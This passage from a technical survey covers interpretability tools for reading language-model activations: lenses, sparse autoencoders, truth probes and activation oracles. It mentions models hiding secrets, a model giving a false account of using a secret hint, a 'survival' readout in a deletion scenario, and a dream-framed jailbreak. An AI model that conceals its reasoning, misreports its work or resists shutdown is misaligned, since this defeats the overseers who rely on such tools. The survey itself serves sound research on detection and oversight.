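The swaps are strong evidence that the directions matter, but "France" and "Paris" may share a direction for Frenchness, in which case editing the country also edits the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer, which counts against a shared direction there. But in Nanda's replication on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. His team reproduced the multilingual and spelling results, got weaker effects for reports and for thinking on request, and failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results. Differences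 in the model or mistakes in the replication could explain those failures.

In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. It ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands at most layers, and fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so this may be weak evidence about current models.

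Anthropic acknowledges that the lens captures the workspace only approximately and can't identify concepts that need more than one token. The researchers also don't know what determines which information enters the J-space, and they say the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences.

The one-token limit depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and Nanda's team saw them in readouts at ambiguous sentences, including lines of verse that look like prose. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same idea but have no single token for it. Some methods partly get around this limit. *Silent Dissent* searches for a name by the first token of each of its main words. A template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B compares the activation with directions for more than 13,000 words and phrases, so it can return "New Zealand"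 or "ice cream".

### Testing and improving lenses

Researchers compare lenses on prompts where they know the unstated word. In a guide to the many variants, mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, describes WorkspaceBench as a benchmark for lenses that read the global workspace, based on a list of what such a reader should do well. Gurnee and colleagues released a separate set of six tests, which several other groups have used or adapted. The table gives an example of each kind:

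| Test | Example | Word to find |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Arithmetic | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven |
| Other languages | The Spanish for "the opposite of 'big' is" | small |
| Rhyme planning | A couplet whose first line ends in "fog" | dog |
| Spelling | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Association | A woman whom strangers film when she goes shopping | fame |

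A common score is the rank of the target word in the readout, where 1 is best. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) takes the best rank for each item across a range of layers and reports the median. Another score is the share of items with the target word in the top ten. Both scores depend on how many layers the researchers read. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found the intermediate step of 21% of two-step questions with a J-lens at one layer of Qwen 3.6 27B, and 41% when it combined the lens's lists from eight layers. Scores for two readers are comparable only if both had a similar number of chances to produce the target word.

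In early layers, J-lens readouts often fill with unrelated fragments. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues that these layers do contain content the model could put into words, but the lens fails to read it. The J-lens uses a gradient that passes back through every later layer, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some steps of the gradient calculation, such as the rescaling factor, as constants, which adds almost no computation.

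The R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, while the J-lens showed it at layer 14. In a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens read "basketball" from the name "Jordan" at layer 4 and the J-lens did so at layer 20. A lens could produce plausible words without reading anything the model uses, so the researchers also removed the intermediate word's direction from the activation on 30 questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell much more when they removed the R-lens direction than when they removed the J-lens direction. The R-lens did not improve readout quality on the smallest models.

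Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented a further version, the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate J to each cluster, and combine the Js with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious tokens. It found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this result as preliminary. Because the J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, it can replace a J-lens without other changes.

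### Sparse autoencoder features

A lens can return only items from a fixed list of words. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list from the model's activations. It gives each feature i a strength

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...,

where each dᵢ is the direction belonging to one feature. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. In the toy model, a feature with e = (0, 0, 1) and b = −0.3 has strength 0.7, while one with e = (1, 0, 0) and the same offset has strength 0. An autoencoder for a real model can be very large. The one that De Schamphelaere and colleagues studied has about 131,000 features for a single layer. Training one takes a large collection of activations, but reading with an existing one is cheap.

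The features have no names at first. To label a feature, researchers search a large body of text for the passages where it is strongest and mark the tokens that activate it. A language model then describes what the passages have in common. A second model can test the description by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

A feature's label depends heavily on the examples it is based on. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared labels based on passages from a corpus with labels based on passages that a trained model had written to activate the same features. The second model recognised 71% of new passages that activated the feature when it used the corpus labels, but only 38% when it used the labels based on generated passages. The generated passages were too similar to one another, which made the labels too narrow. Even a good label can miss many passages that activate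 its feature.

The autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that never occurs in its training data, because a dedicated feature wouldn't reduce the reconstruction error there. This could easily happen with a codename that the target model learned in later fine-tuning. The autoencoder would then express the codename as a mixture of related features or leave it in the difference h − ĥ. A rare concept may also have a feature with a misleading label, if the corpus contains only passages that activate the feature weakly or for another reason. The absence of a feature for a secret is therefore weak evidence that the model has no secret.

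Nanda expects autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also many more unimportant ones and more noise. The J-lens takes fewer resources to make and involves fewer choices.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE

A token list or a set of feature labels still needs interpretation. Two methods from 2024 have the target model produce an explanation itself: Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and SelfIE, by Chen, Vondrick and Mao. The researcher runs the model on the original text and saves an activation h. They then write a new prompt with a placeholder, such as "Explain the meaning of X", and run the same model on it. At a chosen layer they replace the placeholder's activation,

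h_X ← h,

and let the model continue the text. This takes no training, and each answer costs about as much as ordinary text generation. The researcher has to choose the layer the activation comes from, the layer it goes into, and the prompt.

The prompt's wording determines what the model does with the activation. Suppose the activation comes from the name "Michael Jordan" and is inserted at X. Given a prompt to repeat X, the model may output only the name, while given "The sport that X plays is", it may output "basketball". But the model may have retrieved the sport from its own knowledge after the insertion, in response to the prompt. In that case, the answer shows that the activation identifies Jordan, not that it already contained his sport.

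The model may also continue from the words of the prompt if the inserted activation has little effect, either because it is too weak or because it comes from a layer with a different format. The result may still be fluent and specific. Researchers can catch this by running the prompt with no inserted activation and with one from an unrelated text. They can also try several wordings of the prompt and trust only content that persists across them. They need a separate comparison to tell whether the answers are better than those a model gives from the original text alone.

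De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested Patchscopes alongside the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 102 passages that suggest an unstated concept, 92 two-step questions, and 21 prompts that mention a topic or tell the model to focus on one while the text is about something else. The table shows how often the target word appeared in the J-lens's top ten tokens or in any of the other readers' eight generated texts:

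| Reader | Unstated concept | Two-step question | Topic held in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens, one layer | 11% | 21% | 5% |
| J-lens, eight layers | 16% | 41% | 21% |
| Patchscopes | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 48% | 82% | 38% |

Patchscopes did about as well as a one-layer J-lens on two-step questions but found almost none of the unstated concepts. Another prompt or insertion layer might have raised its scores. The natural language autoencoder did far better on all three tests, but it needs two trained language models and produces much longer outputs, which gives it more chances to include the target word.

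The J-lens is more competitive when the activation contains one strong concept. In another test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 known concepts and had a judge use a reader's output to pick each concept from ten options. The judge was right 85% of the time with a summary of the J-lens tokens and 93% of the time with the natural language autoencoder's output.

### Which reader to try first

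For an open model of reasonable size, the best starting point is a ready-made J-lens or J++ lens on the middle layers. These lenses suit content that fits in one word, such as an intermediate step, a planned rhyme or a sign that the model has recognised a test. The logit lens is enough for the last few layers. In the early layers, the R-lens or J++ lens is a better choice than the plain J-lens. With a small model or a newly fitted lens, it makes sense to run the six tests with both the J-lens and the logit lens before relying on either.

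The position in the text matters as much as the layer. In *MicroLens*, "Texas" was readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the end of the question. Swapping it at "Dallas" redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time, but doing so at the end had almost no effect once the information had moved elsewhere. Punctuation is also worth reading because models often gather information about the preceding text there. In a scenario where an AI assistant faced deletion, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found "survival" and Chinese words with similar meanings at a colon in an email's timestamp.

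Sparse autoencoder features are a better first choice for broad properties of a text or user, such as gender in Cywiński and colleagues' tests, if someone has already trained an autoencoder for the right model and layer. For names and phrases of several words, a template lens is the most direct option where one exists. Patchscopes is worth trying when the researcher has a specific question about an activation, such as which person or place it refers to, and can phrase it without suggesting the answer.

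## Finding what a model takes to be true without labels

A lens can show that an activation contains "Paris", but not whether the model takes "Paris is in Italy" to be true. A supervised probe might, but people supply its labels, so it may learn what they believe instead of what the model takes to be true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by relying on logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a model's representation of truth should give them opposite values. They expected few other features to behave this way, and they built Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to find one that does. CCS was the first well-known attempt to answer yes-or-no questions from activations alone.

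### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Researchers first write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the model on both texts and save the activation at the last token of each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

The two activations differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

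h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻.

Suppose one entry of the activation is 3 after every "Yes" and −3 after every "No". Subtracting the average of each group, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, makes this entry 0 everywhere. Suppose another entry is 1 in true texts and −1 in false ones. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, this entry already averages zero in both groups, so the subtraction doesn't change it.

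The last step is to fit a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Call its two outputs p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe's weights, and leaves the model alone, to minimise the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two outputs sum to one. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, the probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05.

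| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives 0.85, which means "Yes". But the last two rows have the same loss and opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also sketched a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

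They tested CCS on six models of the time, including T5 and GPT-J, and ten datasets that covered sentiment, topics, story endings and common sense. Average accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A supervised probe reached 83.7%. (These averages leave out one model, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets.)

The more interesting result for hidden content came from a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy stayed at about 83%. The model wasn't necessarily imitating the errors, because Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers affected behaviour similarly. The prompt's unusual format may have caused the drop.

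### The arbitrary-feature argument

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special claim on this loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and imagine a probe with outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

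consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

A probe can get a perfect loss on every question just by counting letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

A second proof covers probes with less extreme outputs. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but keeps the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would change because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues corrected it to reward outputs near 1 as well, which makes it 0.01 in both cases. Under the corrected loss, a probe can be turned into any other classifier with the same loss by reversing its answers to the right questions.

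The proofs show that suitable probes exist, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. They don't show whether a linear probe could compute a given property from real activations, or whether training would find that probe. For example, a linear probe may be unable to compute letter counts. When activations have more entries than there are training texts, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of those texts, but it would fail on new ones. What CCS finds in practice therefore depends on which features are easy to read from the model's activations, and only experiments can determine that.

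In one of several experiments, Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell from high to chance. Many of its probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Which probes did so depended only on their random starting weights.

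The next experiment added a more realistic distraction to each prompt, a randomly chosen opinion of the review attributed to a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A supervised probe still predicted the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed that she disliked capitalism and refused to label anything a company. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer Alice would give for texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics.

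Farquhar and colleagues point out that, for the explicit opinions, the probe may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. Under either explanation, the probe had not found the model's own judgement. The effect also varied between models. In one instruction-tuned model, the probes followed Alice's opinion only when she repeated it several times.

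### Why the probe finds the wrong feature

The consistency term, which was meant to pick out truth, contributes little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues had already tried a simpler method without this term. It takes the difference h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ for every question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). This method reached 70.1% accuracy, only about a point less than CCS.

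In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On statements about which country a city is in, CCS was 99% accurate with both terms, 98% with only the confidence term, and 70% with only the consistency term. A probe can be confident only if its outputs spread widely, so the confidence term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the paired texts.

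"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel when one is subtracted from the other, and it is less obvious why it doesn't. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that models also represent combinations of features. The change from "negative" to "positive" may then look slightly different in a prompt with "Banana" than in one with "Shed". Subtracting a single average from all the prompts doesn't remove that discrepancy, so the probe can use it to tell the two words apart.

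### Repairs and tests

The proposed remedy, cluster normalisation, subtracts a separate average for each group of similar prompts. It averages the two activations in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately before training the probe. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out in the average, and normalising by cluster should not remove the difference between true and false texts.

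On Mistral-7B with random words added, this repair raised CCS accuracy from 53% to 77%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, accuracy rose from 56% to 77%, although few of the original probes in this model had learned her opinion and most had simply failed. The repair made no difference to CCS's sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims designed to exploit misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. That attribution should not affect a probe that detects the model's own knowledge.

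Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a calculation that has an exact solution. For each direction, they measure how much the two activations in a pair cancel when added, relative to how much the activations vary in that direction. The calculation gives the same result every time, and it returns a ranked list of directions instead of one, which helps diagnose failures. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, CCS did little better than guessing, and two directions stood out. The first separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Nobody had added this distraction to the data, so it is better evidence than "Banana" that the problem occurs in ordinary data. But Schouten and Bloem still needed known answers to choose the second direction over the first.

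The most direct way to test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output is to use models trained to give wrong answers when the prompt contains a certain cue. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, for example, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high. They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

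Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one fitted with the correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. CCS closed 54% of that gap, and the best supervised probe closed 75%. CCS rarely followed the model's false output, which is encouraging for detecting lies. However, the 54% depended on training only on easy questions that the model answered honestly. When CCS was trained on all the questions, as its designers intended, it closed 15% of the gap. They concluded that the method gained nothing directly from doing without labels.

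### Label-free truth probes in 2025 and 2026

CCS is now mostly a baseline that newer methods beat. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. Its accuracy was 77% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 67% for CCS, and 91% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63% for CCS. The comparison favours CCS because it uses the best layer and the better of the two readings in each case.

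Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such benchmarks flatter every method of this kind. They built harder datasets and tested CCS, principal components, several prompting methods and some combinations:

- When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a professor's answer, which agreed at random with the right or wrong solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Cluster normalisation gave CCS no appreciable help.
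- On politicians' statements, nearly every method tracked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether it was accurate, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.
- When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 AUROC at recognising malicious ones.
- On a mixture of maths and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the maths.

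No method did well throughout. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use these failures would go unnoticed, because people use label-free methods when they have no answers to check against.

The single direction that CCS looks for may also not fully capture truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) derived an axis from pairs of true and false statements in small models, using labels only to decide which end was "true". The axis fell further behind a full linear probe in models that could produce fewer of the facts. This fits Burns and colleagues' original condition that the model must be able to judge the statement and must be judging it when researchers record the activation.

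A more promising approach uses unlabelled pairs to find what a probe should ignore. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, fitted an ordinary supervised probe w to activations from the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" They then gave the model the same proposed answers with different instructions, such as replying with "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No". The differences between these activations lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. With those directions as the columns of a matrix E, they removed them from the probe:

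w′ = w − EEᵀw.

Changing the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.650. The corrected probe scored 0.802, almost as high as a probe fitted to the new question with labels. In a task of judging whether a response was safe, the correction raised the score on a negated question from 0.480 to 0.891.

Only the correction is label-free here, but it is better justified than CCS. Jang and colleagues kept the proposed answer fixed and changed the instruction, so most of the change in the activation should concern the instruction. A new instruction could also change the model's judgement, so they repeated the calculation using only pairs in which the model had expressed the same judgement both times, and the result held.

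A label-free objective needs a reason why the wanted feature satisfies it and a reason why no other feature does. CCS has only the first reason. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more rules of logic would supply the second, because the beliefs of a character the model is simulating also follow those rules. One reply is that so few features will satisfy the objective that researchers can list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. But the list could be long, because representing what many different groups and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Readers trained to rebuild an activation from a description have a similar problem, since a description can work for this and still contain false statements.

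If researchers can label some easy cases, a supervised probe fitted to those and tested on harder ones is the better choice. If they have no labels, the ranked list of directions is more informative than a single CCS probe. Adding a random opinion to the prompts is also a useful way to check whether the probe starts to follow it, though a probe that passes could still follow a distraction the researchers didn't test.

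## Training a model to answer questions about activations

A probe answers one question, which researchers must choose before training it. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers any question about them in ordinary words. Researchers can ask the same oracle "Is this statement true?" and "What is the secret word?" without retraining it. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed this task and compared its training method to the one that teaches language models to answer questions about images.

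### How an oracle learns

Training requires activations, questions about them and the right answers. Pan and colleagues get the answers from prompts. Suppose a model's system prompt, which comes before the user's first message, includes an instruction to talk like a pirate. The researchers run the model on a conversation with this instruction, save its activations, and train a second model to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from them. In some examples, the second model gets activations only from the user's message, which doesn't mention pirates. It has to rely on whatever trace the instruction left in those activations.

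Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a general-purpose reader. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt contains one question mark for each activation, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching question mark:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

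where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to (0, 5) before adding it, and the result is (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) gives the same result. Activations from any layer therefore arrive at the same strength, as do differences between two activations, but the oracle can't tell how large the original was. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the oracle's activations at the question marks grew 100,000-fold during training.

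They also added two kinds of training data to Pan and colleagues' system prompts:

| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction in the prompt |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" | Labels in existing datasets |
| Surrounding text | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the activation | The text itself |

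Training on 400,000 examples gave better results on most tests when the mixture included surrounding text, and training on the full million gave better results still. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end chip for Qwen3-8B. For the newer Qwen3.6-27B, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports about 36 hours on one chip. The code had to be corrected first, because the original settings would have added trainable weights to only a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens. The new model uses different names for the rest.

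An oracle may need very little training to use abilities its base model already has. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* replaced about 175 million trained weights with about 295,000 and still got surprisingly good results.

### Free answers and guesses about activations

Nobody has to examine an activation and write down what it contains to produce the training answers. When the question is about surrounding text, the answer comes from the document itself, and when it is about a system prompt, the answer comes from that prompt. The classification data uses labels, but they come from datasets that people had already built for other purposes.

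All these answers describe the text, but the oracle is supposed to describe the activation. Training on them assumes that the activation contains the answer, and nobody has checked this for each example. The next ten words of a web page, for example, may depend on something its author knew and the model didn't. The labels for true and false statements have the same weakness here as in training a supervised probe, because they record facts about the world rather than the model's own judgement.

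These mismatches also affect what the oracle outputs when an activation lacks the answer. The oracle can then reduce its training error only by guessing the most likely answer, and training doesn't reward it for reporting that the information is missing. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer wrongly and were never trained to express uncertainty.

### Results on fine-tuned models

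Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from an ordinary model, then applied it to fine-tuned copies of that model. Besides its gains on the Taboo word and the coded instruction, the oracle identified the user's gender 97% of the time, more often than any earlier method that read activations and about as often as the best prompting method. It needed one question per secret, while the earlier methods required up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task.

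The invented biographies were harder. The researchers had shuffled the facts so that guessing from the name would usually fail. A man called Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice. Given activations from "My name is" followed by a name, an untrained copy of the model gave the right fact about 5% of the time. Trained oracles did so about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but linear probes had reached only 25% on a related dataset. On yes-or-no questions, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the fine-tuned models whose activations they read, which suggests the activations contained facts the models had trouble using in that format.

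To test for harmful tendencies, the researchers fine-tuned six models to give reckless advice about money, extreme sports or health, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original version a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the difference in activations over the first ten tokens. An agent based on GPT-5 used the oracle's descriptions to work out what each model had learned. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as it did with Minder and colleagues' method, which required tuning for each task, and slightly more than an agent that could only chat with the models.

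A score of 2 means the agent found the topic, such as finance, but didn't notice anything wrong with the advice. Only one of the six models had become broadly misaligned, so a higher score may have been impossible for the other five. Still, these scores are only evidence that an oracle can find the subject of the fine-tuning, and they don't show that it can recognise a harmful tendency.

### Vague, invented or available from the text

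Other researchers had much less success on models without planted secrets. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the released oracles mainly to the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. Across 77 tests on 33 problems in areas such as geometry, physics and logic, a grader judged 49.4% of the answers vague. A typical vague answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is hard to prove wrong because it is true of almost any maths problem.

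The oracle often invented its more specific answers. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it answered that the model was unsure how many fish were in a pond and was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. For a problem about arranging plates, it mentioned the letters of "BANANA". That answer also concerned arrangements, so the oracle may have picked up the type of problem and made up the rest.

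The oracle's correct answers are also in doubt, because it was trained mostly to predict nearby text and is therefore likely to rely on text inversion. To test this, Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They inserted the same short stretch of reasoning after both, so the oracle received activations from identical tokens in different contexts. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never named the missing fact.

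They saw a similar pattern when Qwen broke off its reasoning to reconsider. About 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific, or about 5% after excluding cases where a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that Qwen reconsidered for a new reason. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of them, each time by repeating a word that appeared just before the activations.

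An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. When asked about topics that Qwen censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle revealed the censored facts at least as often without activations inserted as with them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so it already contained those facts, and training it as an oracle had apparently made it less likely to withhold them.

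The oracle did better at choosing among four possible reasons for a change in the reasoning. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same tokens, though there were just 15 questions. The oracle was also very sensitive to steering. When the researchers added a pirate direction to the model's activations at low strength, the oracle described the mysteries of the sea before the model's text showed any change. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a secret into a model may act much like adding such a direction, which would explain why oracles do well on model organisms and poorly on ordinary reasoning.

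### Questions about reasoning the oracle hasn't seen

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the trouble to the training data. The system-prompt questions often ask for details that the activations may not contain, which rewards guessing. The replacement data starts from reasoning that the target model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The oracle gets only activations from the first part.

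This is still a guess about what the activations contain, but a better one, because the same model went on to write the answer. It doesn't fully rule out recovery of the text, since the oracle is a copy of the target and could in principle reconstruct the problem and work out the next step itself.

Bauer and colleagues also replaced the web pages used for predicting surrounding text with the target's own reasoning, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injected activation. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes detecting missing information, predicting a number before the model writes it, and giving different answers for identical tokens from different contexts.

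On a scale where 0 is chance, the original method scored 0.244 and the full new one scored 0.435. Changing only the question data raised the score to 0.310, the largest gain from any one change. Changing only the source of the surrounding text raised it to 0.274. The score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205 above chance, a large relative improvement but still low.

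They judge that the oracle has become considerably easier to use but only marginally more capable. It follows instructions better and gives more specific answers that a researcher can check. Oracles they trained for particular tasks often matched a linear probe but never clearly outperformed it. An oracle is therefore hard to justify when a researcher can label examples for the question. They recommend it for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer.

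The two groups disagree about sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards the user's view. Bauer and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On their version of the task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC, and theirs was at most 0.60. Their test used only 20 prompts, so the difference may come from the examples.

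*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) inserts activations from every layer of the target model into the corresponding layers of the oracle. Over a third of the training data concerns what the target assumes about its user, and another quarter trains the oracle to predict the target's responses or next reasoning steps.

### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An ordinary oracle gives no indication of which part of an activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the answer depend on a short list that people can inspect. Their system has two parts. An encoder converts each activation a into concept strengths and keeps only the largest, and a decoder, which is a copy of the target model with extra trained weights, answers the question from what remains:

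a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b).

W_enc holds the directions of 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 strongest to zero, and W_emb turns those 16 into a vector, which the decoder receives instead of the full activation. If there were three concepts and TopK kept two, strengths of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9 would become 0, 1.4 and 0.9. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many questions.

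The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, reads 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder passes on concepts from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. As with an ordinary autoencoder, a separate language model labels each concept from the passages that activate it most. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user. The question data addresses the guess about activations in another way. It includes only conversations where the target's answers to several questions were consistent with the supposed assumption, which is evidence about the model and not just the prompt.

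Huang and colleagues tested the system on prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time. An oracle without the concept list did so less than 30% of the time, as did asking Llama directly. On another trick, removing the list more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the list's 16 concepts left out important information. Removing the list also gave the best results when Llama had used a secret hint to name a large prime number. When asked how it found the number, Llama tended to answer that it had used a clever calculation.

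The list is most useful for checking a surprising answer. Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is usually the user's safety, but the decoder's answer was legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support because a separate process wrote the labels. But the decoder reads the same concepts, so if the encoder activates a legal concept by mistake, the label and the answer will both suggest liability. The label is also broad enough to cover full stops and references to future events.

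A second case has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the strongest over 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is evidence from changing the model rather than from reading the same concepts again.

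### Blind spots for a constant secret

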